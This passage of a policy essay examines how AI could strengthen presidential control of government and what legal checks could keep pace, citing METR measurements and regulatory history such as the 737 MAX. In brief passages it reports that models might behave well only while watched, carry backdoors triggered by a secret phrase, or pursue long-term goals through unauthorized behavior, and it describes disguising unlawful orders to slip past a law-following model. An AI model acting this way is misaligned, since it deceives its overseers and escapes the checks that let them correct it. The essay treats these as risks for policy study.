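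In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, tried part of this, at least crudely. It asked federal employees to list what they had done that week and used an AI model from Meta to help judge whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein later said he did not know how far the effort got.

Rozenshtein said so in an interview with Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under George W. Bush. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Goldsmith doubts that the government is competent enough to build such a system within three to five years. He also asks how a model could represent a president whose wishes are unclear. His example is a second American strike on a suspected drug boat in September 2025, which Trump later said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein answered that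 the model would help least with prominent decisions like that one, because the president's advisers already think hard about them. It would help most in obscure offices, and it would only have to reflect the president's wishes better than the current staff do. He said that even a 10 percent increase in a president's power would be a very big deal. This argument is less dramatic than the one in the lecture and easier to believe.

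In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, expects presidents to gain more from information that flows up to them. DiNapoli imagines a single model in the Oval Office that draws on data from across the government and advises the president directly. The Fourth Amendment and the Presidential Records Act would limit it somewhat, but most current restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president. The two designs would also reinforce each other, because a president who can see what every office is doing can better correct it.

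### The double black box

Outsiders would find this kind of control hardest to challenge in national security. *The Double Black Box* (Deeks, 2025) describes hard-to-understand AI systems operating inside secret programs. An overseer who gains access to such a program still faces a model whose reasoning even its designers can't fully explain.

*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) reviews the book and explains how this affects particular overseers. Government lawyers judging whether an operation is legal may be unable to trace the data behind it, especially if a contractor trained the model. Members of Congress may not learn how much autonomy a weapon had, or whether analysts used AI to write an intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. In the phone-records case, Judge Walton could restrict the NSA because he could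 compare its list of numbers with a legal standard. A model that scores people as suspicious may not produce anything a judge could check in this way.

Deeks wants Congress to require reports on high-risk uses of AI and to create a Joint Committee on AI. Patel replies that reporting rules are written for separate events, such as a covert operation, while a system that helps run a battlefield may run continuously. The new committee could also come to champion the technology it oversees, as members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did with the atomic program. Deeks notes that both parties see AI as the key to competing with China, which could give the committee a similar sense of mission.

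In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) propose a research agenda on these worries. O'Keefe and Winter work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group. All three expect AI staff, by default, to carry out unlawful orders that people might resist and to keep secrets that people might leak. AI systems could also act before a court had time to stop them, and could hide online that they worked for the government. The three ask whether designers could make such systems obey court orders automatically or report abuses to Congress, and which kinds of bureaucratic friction are worth keeping. They acknowledge that AI has yet to transform the executive branch, so the best evidence on the value of such friction comes from human officials.

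### When officials refused

Richard Nixon's attempt to use the tax system against his opponents is an example of refusal that worked. In September 1972 the White House counsel, John Dean, gave the IRS commissioner, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred people to investigate. Walters took it to Treasury Secretary George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked the list in his safe. Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) points out that Nixon could have fired either man. They refused anyway because they believed they had their own duty to execute the law faithfully, and the agency's strong tradition of independence supported them. But the IRS did not always resist. From 1969 to 1973, a special unit there gathered files on more than 11,000 people and organizations, many of them political activists.

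At My Lai, a village in South Vietnam, several American soldiers refused to shoot, but others killed hundreds of unarmed people on March 16, 1968. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers, got some of them out and reported the killing. These men saved lives but did not stop the massacre, and officers then covered it up. The public learned of it 20 months later, after a veteran named Ronald Ridenhour wrote to Congress and the journalist Seymour Hersh investigated. O'Keefe and colleagues include My Lai in a list of scandals that came to light only because insiders spoke up.

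The difference was how easily others could bypass the people who refused. An order to audit someone had to pass through the commissioner, while any soldier at My Lai could carry out an order to shoot. No one knows how often refusal works, partly because an official who quietly ignores an order may leave no trace. But obedience was common even in programs that later shocked the public. NSA analysts selected private telegrams under SHAMROCK for years, and none of them ended the program. Rozenshtein's argument probably overstates how much officials' consciences restrained past governments.

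The argument is stronger for leaks, because one person can expose a program that thousands of others accept. Rozenshtein reports that in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to analyze video, 20 people can now do work that once took 2,000. Suppose each person has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing an abuse in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one exposure that year is about 86 percent with 2,000 people and about 2 percent with 20. The real odds are unknown, but a program with a small staff is much easier to keep secret.

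Most of the older checks did not depend on an official disobeying orders. Railroads, conservatives and opponents of nuclear plants could see what an agency had done and fought it themselves. Checking the surveillance programs did depend on one, because their targets did not know about them. So losing human staff would matter less at an AI regulator that publishes its rules and faces companies with good lawyers than in the classified testing that the NSA now helps run.

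### Whether tighter control is more democratic

Goldsmith also asks why presidential control is necessarily bad, since voters elect the president but not the civil service. Delay by officials can block a reform as easily as an abuse. If a candidate wins by promising faster permits, for example, an official who stalls them is frustrating the voters as well as the president. Bullock and colleagues see a similar benefit for legislatures, because AI could carry their instructions to agencies more faithfully than people do.

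But elections are a poor way to supervise individual decisions. The Daily Journal's *The unitary executive needs a legislative counterweight* observes that voters judge presidents on their general performance, and that a second-term president does not face them again. Hardly anyone would change their vote over how a model scored asylum applications, even if they knew about it. Rozenshtein adds that the public's will may be better expressed through a balance among the president, Congress and the civil service. He suggests imagining the same tool in the other party's hands.

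The argument from democracy is much stronger for policy than for individual cases. A president who favors drilling can reasonably expect that view to shape a rule on wetlands, but should have no say in whose taxes the IRS audits. Rosenblum and Hills (2026), in *Presidential Administration After Arthrex*, argue that, for the sake of good administration, the law can sometimes limit a president to supervising officials rather than controlling them. A statute could apply the same idea to AI by barring the use of any model of the president's preferences in decisions about particular people.

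### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

If the danger is that AI will obey any order, its designers could try to build systems that refuse some orders. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, contrast "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever that helped the person giving orders, with "law-following" AI, which would serve that person loyally but refuse to break a core set of laws. In one example, which resembles abuses of the Nixon years, AI henchmen at the IRS could pick the president's opponents for audits and leave no record of a decision for anyone to challenge.

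The idea has roots in existing law, under which an employee or other agent has no duty to obey an unlawful instruction (O'Keefe et al., 2025, *Law-Following AI*). Soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, and civil servants have a right to refuse them, though its limits are unclear. AI has no legal duties at present, so the proposal would make AI agents "legal actors", with duties under the law but not necessarily any rights. Congress could then refuse to fund government AI agents until officials had shown, by a specified test, that the agents follow the law.

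Such a system could be more dependable than people. Walters had to risk his job, but a model has no career to protect, and every copy of it could refuse the same order. However, every copy would also share any flaw. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a model might behave well only while it is being watched, or contain a backdoor that lets someone switch off its limits with a secret phrase. An official could also disguise an illegal order by asking for audits of everyone with certain donations and deductions instead of naming the president's enemies.

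If a model is meant to refuse unlawful orders, someone must also decide what the law requires. Presidents claim the authority to interpret it for the executive branch, often through opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel. If the model had to accept those opinions, a compliant lawyer could get it to carry out an unlawful order by declaring the order legal. Many orders are harmful but legal. Human officials sometimes delay those too, but a model that refuses only unlawful orders would carry them out at once.

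AI companies can't easily provide this check on their own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic arose because the company set conditions on military use, while the Pentagon wanted to use its models for all lawful purposes. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the government's two designations of the company unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic's conditions went further than a ban on unlawful orders, so the case provides little evidence about whether law-following AI would work. But it shows that the government can drop a supplier that refuses and look for a more willing one. A funding condition set by Congress would apply to every supplier, but to enforce it Congress would need testers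 who could examine the systems agencies actually use, including the classified ones.

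## Whether checks can keep pace when AI moves faster than lawmaking

A ban on government AI that obeys unlawful orders would do the most good if Congress passed it before agencies had built their work around such systems. The same is true of most checks on an AI regulator. Whether Congress could act in time depends on how fast it passes laws and how fast AI advances. Researchers have measured both, though the figures for AI are much harder to interpret.

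### How long laws and rules take

Congress can act quickly in an emergency. It passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in 2008 it approved a $700 billion bank rescue two weeks after the Treasury asked for one. Both laws mainly gave the executive branch new powers. Laws that constrain an industry tend to take longer. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which rewrote financial regulation, 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and agencies then had to write hundreds of rules to implement it. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted its rule on recovering executives' bonuses more than 12 years after the act passed.

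The Environmental Protection Agency took three years and received 700,000 comments when it lowered its annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter of air. Workplace safety standards have taken even longer. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that new ones had taken more than seven years on average, and the slowest had taken 19. According to Caputo, fear of lawsuits leads agencies to write longer preambles and to negotiate early with companies likely to sue. Moving the process online has not helped much, because a campaign can now submit a million form letters without changing which comments the agency's lawyers study. But notice and comment also restrains the agency, so a regulator that skipped it to save time would be harder to control.

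Europe has been no faster. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 39 months later. The original draft had no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT while legislators were negotiating, and the final text has a separate chapter on such models. The Act's duties began to apply in stages from February 2025. The main rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards were not ready. With the full delay, they would apply more than six years after the first draft.

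### How fast AI improves

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

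METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, but growth since 2024 has been faster. A LessWrong post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, puts it at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a round figure of four months. The best models have also become too capable for the original test to measure reliably. METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Models did worse on the tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful.

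OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finish research tasks at the company without human help, a measure closer to ordinary work. In October they completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents did better in October on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably lag behind such figures because research has many other bottlenecks.

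Progress may also be accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the plausible range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

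### What a late check would face

If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every *d* months, and a check arrives *L* months after the power it should restrain, task length grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in the meantime. With METR's original doubling time of seven months and a delay of three years, the factor is 2^(36/7), or about 35. With the same delay and a doubling time of 3.6 months, it is 2^10, or 1,024, enough to turn a one-hour task into about six months of full-time work.

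| Delay before the check | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 8 | 10 |
| 22 months (Dodd-Frank) | 9 | 45 | 69 |
| 3 years (fine-particle standard) | 35 | 512 | 1,024 |

The large numbers are sensitive to small errors in the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis that allowed for uncertainty in the human times, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. But even a 10 percent error would put the three-year figure anywhere between about 550 and 2,200. If the pace doubled again, the factor would be about a million, and a one-hour task would become 500 years of full-time work. It is hard to say what such a task would be, so the formula is not a credible forecast that far out.

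Difficulty also doesn't always rise in proportion to task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reexamined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The formula is more useful for comparing delays. At the current rate, each 3.6 months that Congress cuts from a delay would halve the growth a check must handle.

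### Why capability is not yet state power

METR tests what models can do, but a check has to restrain what officials do with them. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) called it unclear how rapid gains in capability translated into real-world impact. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this impact will take decades, because people have to turn new methods into products and organizations then have to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which would include much of what governments do.

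Data from AI companies partly support them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares a projection of METR's trend with OpenAI's internal results, both at an 80 percent success rate. The projection for September 1 was tasks of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's own figure, which implies that OpenAI's agents could reliably do only tasks of about 12 minutes. Some critics reply that the internal work may include tasks that are impossible for anyone. Even so, if the companies that build the models get much less from them in practice than in tests, a tax office probably will too, and it would need better than 80 percent reliability.

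Money is another obstacle. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day on agents. If one employee of the government's AI testing center spent at that rate, the center's annual budget would last about 14 months.

Federal agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI by April 2026, including 445 that the government classes as high-impact, according to Caputo. He doubts that these uses will soon transform agencies' work, because agencies have a poor record with new technology. Rozenshtein reported in 2025 that federal uses of generative AI had grown ninefold in a year. That is nearly as fast as METR's horizons have grown, but the number of projects is little guide to how much any of them changes an agency's work.

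Slow adoption offers less protection against a small, secret unit. A few analysts with a capable model could search intercepted messages or look for flaws in foreign software without retraining a whole department. Many of the limits on adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, such as liability and safety rules, also work poorly on classified programs. Slow adoption should therefore give overseers the most time in ordinary agencies and the least in intelligence, where an effective check took 23 years to arrive last time.

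### Sunset clauses and the bank-rescue inspector

A remedy has to shorten the delay between a new power and the check on it, or slow the technology. Congress can shorten the delay by creating the check in the same statute that grants the power, as it did with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. It did so again in 2001 and 2008, in different ways.

The Patriot Act set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. But the deadline gave critics some leverage. The renewal law let companies challenge certain secret orders in court, and it required the Justice Department's inspector general to audit the FBI's use of national security letters, which demand customer records without a judge's approval. A year later, the inspector general reported widespread misuse of the letters.

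One of the two provisions that kept an expiry date was Section 215, on business records. Two months after the 2006 renewal, it became the legal basis for the bulk collection of phone records. The deadlines achieved little in 2010 and 2011, when Congress renewed the provision again and many members knew nothing of the program. By the next deadline, in June 2015, the program was public, and opponents could block the provision by delaying renewal until it expired. They let it lapse for a day, and Congress restored it only in a law that ended bulk collection.

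The Treasury's first draft of the 2008 bank rescue law was three pages long and would have barred courts from reviewing its decisions. Congress dropped that clause and added several overseers, including a special inspector general with $50 million, subpoena power and no other program to watch. Neil Barofsky, a former federal prosecutor, took office as inspector general ten weeks after the law passed. By then the Treasury had already put $115 billion into eight large banks.

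Barofsky's investigators helped stop $553 million in rescue money from going to Colonial Bank, which was at the center of a mortgage fraud. Lee Farkas, the chairman of the mortgage company behind the scheme, received a 30-year prison sentence. By the office's own count, its investigations eventually recovered more than $11 billion. The office had much less effect on policy. In November 2009 Barofsky criticized the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for letting the insurer AIG's trading partners collect the full value of their contracts, but the money had already been paid and he could only make recommendations. Still, the office avoided the failure of the joint committee, whose members wanted the atomic program to grow, because an inspector general makes a reputation by finding fraud and waste.

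The two designs could make up for each other's weaknesses, since the inspector could find things out but not stop them, and the sunset clause depended on what legislators happened to know when a power came up for renewal. A law on AI could require an inspector to publish a report a few months before each expiry date. The date would also have to come fairly soon. The seven-year sunset in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act allows for 12 doublings, a factor of about 4,000, even at METR's original, slower rate.

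### If the emergency never ends

Sunset clauses rest on the hope that legislators will be calmer when the deadline comes. Rozenshtein argues that AI could remove that hope. He thinks emergency powers have been tolerable because emergencies were rare and eventually ended. AI lets hostile states and other attackers find and exploit weaknesses continuously, so the threat may never recede. He imagines an attack on the power grid that leads the government to monitor all network traffic. The attack ends within 48 hours, but the monitoring continues and makes it easier for the government to act on the next emergency. The president's own AI systems might also help decide what counts as an emergency.

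Under those conditions, every expiry date would fall during a crisis. Few legislators would want to let a defensive power lapse when an attack might be a week away, so renewal would become routine. There would then be no period of calm in which government power could shrink, even partly, as it does in the ratchet that Robert Higgs described.

Something similar has already happened without AI. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one over Iran every year since 1979. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 emergencies still in force, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that they used to be temporary. The annual deadline is a weak check because the president, who holds the emergency powers, also decides whether to keep them. Congress can end an emergency early, but since a Supreme Court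 decision in 1983 it has needed the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Rozenshtein suggests a limit of 30 or 60 days without renewal. This would be a real constraint if Congress had to approve the renewal, because the power would then end if Congress did nothing. He admits that a president could veto such a law, interpret it narrowly or hide the relevant AI systems by classifying them. Still, some checks can work while a threat lasts. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records while the government was still fighting terrorism, though that took nine years. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had used for many of his tariffs did not authorize them, which took about one year. Checks this slow would come far too late to prevent harm from an automated cyberattack, but they could still stop a program from becoming permanent.

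Congress could also tie the review to changes in the technology. Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger", which would require a new public process whenever an agency updates its AI system enough to alter the rule it applies. An agency could replace its model many times in seven years, and a fixed sunset date would not prompt a review of any of those changes until the end. But the agency would probably be the first to judge whether a change was big enough, so someone outside it would need access to the system to dispute that judgment.

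### Preparing authority in advance

Another way to shorten the delay is to set up institutions before anyone knows exactly what they will have to do. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that because competent institutions take years to build, governments should start now rather than regulate AI heavily or wait for certainty. They recommend powers to gather information from developers, protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, channels for sharing information with allies, capacity to test models before release, and legal definitions that officials can update faster than Congress can amend a statute. They expect taxpayers to bear most of the cost and companies to face little burden. That is plausible for staff and laboratories but less so for mandatory testing, which they also recommend.

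The Food and Drug Administration's handling of COVID-19 shows what such preparation can achieve. In 2004 Congress expanded the agency's power to authorize unapproved medical products in an emergency. In 2020 the FDA used that power to authorize Pfizer's vaccine three weeks after the company applied, following a public meeting of outside experts. The same power had let the agency make a mistake quickly that March, when it authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump was promoting, on weak evidence. But the power also let the agency reverse itself quickly, and it withdrew the authorization in June, after better evidence came in.

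Amodei wrote in June that early government action on AI was at least a year behind the technology, and he wants legislators to lay foundations now for a faster response to new dangers. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI systems can complete, grow about tenfold in a year, so the argument for preparing is strong.

Winter and Bullock's recommendations are weaker on who would watch the government. They would mostly help officials learn about companies, and do much less to help outsiders learn about officials. A dormant power can also be used for a purpose Congress never considered, as when Franklin Roosevelt used the 1917 trading law to close the banks. Congress would do better to create and fund the overseer at the same time as the power, so that the inspector is already at work when officials first use it. In 2008, $115 billion went out during a ten-week gap before the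 inspector started work.

### Slowing AI down

The remaining option is to lengthen the doubling time. The most specific proposal is Amodei's November plan, which would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. If a 90-day wait stretched every six-month development cycle to nine months, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 to 5.4 months, and growth over a three-year rulemaking would fall from a factor of about 1,000 to about 100. The real effect would probably be smaller, because developers could keep working with their older models during the wait.

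A ninety-day wait is far too short for Congress or an agency to write a rule, but long enough to test a model. METR says one of its evaluations usually takes at least one to two weeks. The wait would therefore help most if officials already had the authority to act on what testers found. Otherwise, testers might discover a serious problem in the second week and have no one to report it to with the power to act.

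In an open letter in July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their request implies that governments could not yet reliably slow AI even if they decided to. It carries some weight because the signers work for the companies that such tools would slow down.

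OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on November 30 that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Unlike a fixed waiting period, a limit tied to ability takes effect when the ability arrives, whatever the doubling time. But it needs a good measure of ability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A single number may mislead, though. METR's November results show that models that excel at checkable tasks can still be poor at tasks that need judgment.

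Someone would also have to decide whether the safeguards were adequate. If the companies decided together, they would be judging their own products, and an agreement among competitors to hold back better products could violate antitrust law. If Congress gave the decision to officials, those officials could delay one developer's model while its rivals moved ahead. At the current rate of AI progress, even a three-month delay would hurt the developer, so it would need a court that could rule within weeks. The railroads' cases against the early ICC took four years.

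## Whether a regulator can oversee firms that know more than it does

To rule within weeks on a blocked AI model, a court would need someone other than the developer to explain what the model does. Few people outside the leading companies can do that. Railroad and drug regulators also began by knowing less than the firms they regulated, and some of them found ways to reduce that disadvantage.

### Who knew more in earlier industries

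Complaints that industry had outgrown the state are older than any federal regulator. City Journal quotes a writer in *The Atlantic* who described the power of the railroads in 1881 and concluded that "the forces of capital and industry have outgrown the forces of our government". When Congress created the ICC six years later, only the railroads knew what it cost them to move a load of freight. Drug makers likewise knew more than officials about what went into their products.

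Nuclear energy was the exception, because the government had built the first reactors, employed many of the physicists and classified much of what they knew. Private companies had to learn the business from the state. But a regulator that understands an industry can still hide what it knows, particularly if it also promotes that industry, as the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did. In 1957 the AEC published a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory, which estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. Brookhaven's scientists redid the study for larger reactors in the mid-1960s and got worse figures, which the AEC withheld from the public until 1973.

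### Accounts, examiners and fees

The Interstate Commerce Commission learned about railroads largely through their bookkeeping. Each company had sorted its costs in its own way, so an outsider could not tell whether a high rate reflected high costs or creative accounting. The Hepburn Act barred railroads from keeping any accounts except those the commission prescribed, and let the commission send examiners to inspect them. Once every railroad reported track repairs on the same line, an odd figure stood out, and an examiner could ask about it without knowing how to run a railroad. Harder questions still took a long time. In 1913 Congress told the commission to value all the railroads' property, which took about twenty years.

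A regulator could make AI developers run the same tests in the same way and report the results, but AI has no unit of measurement as settled as the dollar. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy point out that models soon reach the top score on any benchmark, that results often omit uncertainty, and that a certificate issued on one date is a poor guide to a system that keeps changing.

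Bank regulators went further and placed examiners inside the banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps teams permanently in the largest ones. They read internal reports, question managers and can demand corrections in private, long before they could win a lawsuit. There is decent evidence that close supervision helps. The Federal Reserve's regional banks concentrate on the largest banks in their own districts, so two banks of equal size can get different amounts of scrutiny depending on how large the other banks in their districts are. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser found in 2020 that the more closely watched banks held safer loans and grew no more slowly than the others.

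But resident examiners mostly see what the bank records and sends them. About 65 of the Comptroller's examiners worked at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when one trading unit lost $6.2 billion. Senate investigators found that the bank had left the unit's figures out of routine reports and that the examiners had failed to insist on getting them. At Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, supervisors did know about many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them. It had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as its peers.

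In the 1980s new drugs often waited more than two years for a decision because the FDA had too few reviewers. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began paying a fee with each application, and the FDA used the money to hire about 600 more staff. In return it accepted deadlines, now normally ten months for an ordinary drug and six for an urgent one. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026. If AI developers paid that much for each of ten frontier models a year, the fees would total nearly five times the current budget of the US testing center.

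Companies owe the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so it does not buy approval. The deadlines may have compromised safety, though. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, a finding the FDA disputed. The industry also gained regular influence over the program's terms, because Congress renews the program every five years and the FDA negotiates with companies before each renewal.

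### What the FAA did not learn about the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft, so it has long taken the cheaper approach of letting some of the manufacturers' own employees approve designs on its behalf. From 2009 Boeing could choose and manage these employees itself. About 1,500 of them did the FAA's work while reporting to Boeing managers, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. When certification of the 737 MAX began, the FAA kept most of the 87 certification plans for its own staff, but by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of them to Boeing.

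The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose back down without a command from the pilot. In the original design it worked only at high speed and moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly if that sensor failed.

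Some FAA staff knew about the low-speed version of MCAS, but the group that decided what pilots needed to learn did not. Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked that group to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and it agreed. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, a delay the pilot judged catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of the result, and none reported it to the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

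A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 after a faulty sensor triggered its flight-control software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Ignorance does not fully explain that decision, because the agency's own analysts estimated that December that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019.

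That October, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had given fragments of information about the system to separate groups, and no one at the agency had put them together. A House committee published its own investigation in September 2020. In January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A jury later acquitted Forkner, the only person prosecuted.

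In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve each person who acts on its behalf inside a company. The agency may not delegate its judgment of a critical new design feature until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and managers may not interfere with employees doing the FAA's work.

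Congress kept delegation because the FAA could not have replaced 1,500 engineers. The new law changed who approved the FAA's representatives, but Boeing still employed them. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. The next month, outside experts whom Congress had asked to review Boeing reported that many employees still doubted they could raise concerns without retaliation.

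### The gap in 2026

Even in 2016, the FAA had legal authority over Boeing, a century of aviation experience and the right to see any document it knew to ask for. The Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, has none of these. Its annual budget of $10 million would pay for about 40 people at a full cost of $250,000 each, with nothing left for computing. Spending $10 billion on AI puts a developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Even if a developer spread that sum over three years, it would spend more than 300 times the center's budget each year.

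Pay is the hardest part of the gap to close. Most federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. At that average, CAISI's whole budget would cover awards for fewer than seven employees.

| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | Leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual money | $10 million | About $80 million | More than $3 billion (FRONTIER Act's top tier, if spread over three years) |
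| Staff | At most about 40 on that budget | More than 100 technical staff | About 4,000 at OpenAI in 2025 |
| Pay | Salaries up to about $200,000 | Advertised salaries up to about £145,000 | Stock awards averaging $1.5 million at OpenAI in 2025 |
| Access to unreleased models | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Complete |

More money alone would not solve the problem of access to models. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note that companies grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. A tester who publishes something embarrassing may therefore find it harder to get access to the next model. However, not all developers want a weak center. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to ABC News.

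The center also has trouble keeping staff. Chris Fall, who replaced the director dismissed in April, resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information cited by Reuters (2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). An office this small can lose much of its experience when three senior officials leave.

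The UK institute has shown that a government can recruit some of the talent it needs. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute's tests have documented frontier models pursuing long-term goals through unauthorized behavior, according to the abstract of a paper by the law professor Kevin Frazier, reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Frazier nonetheless concludes that existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting such risks or judging the companies' safeguards.

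### How ignorance spreads to courts and Congress

Judges review an agency's decision on the agency's own record, so they miss whatever the agency failed to learn. If a lawsuit had challenged the 737 MAX's certification in 2017, the judge would have looked for supporting evidence and a reasoned explanation in the file, and probably found both. But the file would not have contained Boeing's ten-second simulator result. Substantial-evidence review allows a judge to catch an agency that ignores what it knows, but not to discover a fact that only the company has.

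Legislators are in much the same position. On October 5, 2018, President Trump signed a law pressing the FAA to delegate more of its work to manufacturers. The first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX came 24 days later. Companies had told members of Congress for years that the FAA was too slow, and members had little technical staff of their own to tell them what the agency was missing.

The railroad commission had the advantage that shippers knew what they paid and what goods sold for at the other end of the line, so a judge heard from two well-informed sides. In a dispute over an unreleased model, the developer may be the only party who has used it. Competitors understand the technology, but they cannot see the model and have a reason to exaggerate the dangers of a rival's model. An official who wants to punish a developer could also overstate a danger, and the judge would struggle to tell.

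### Expertise inside government and Congress

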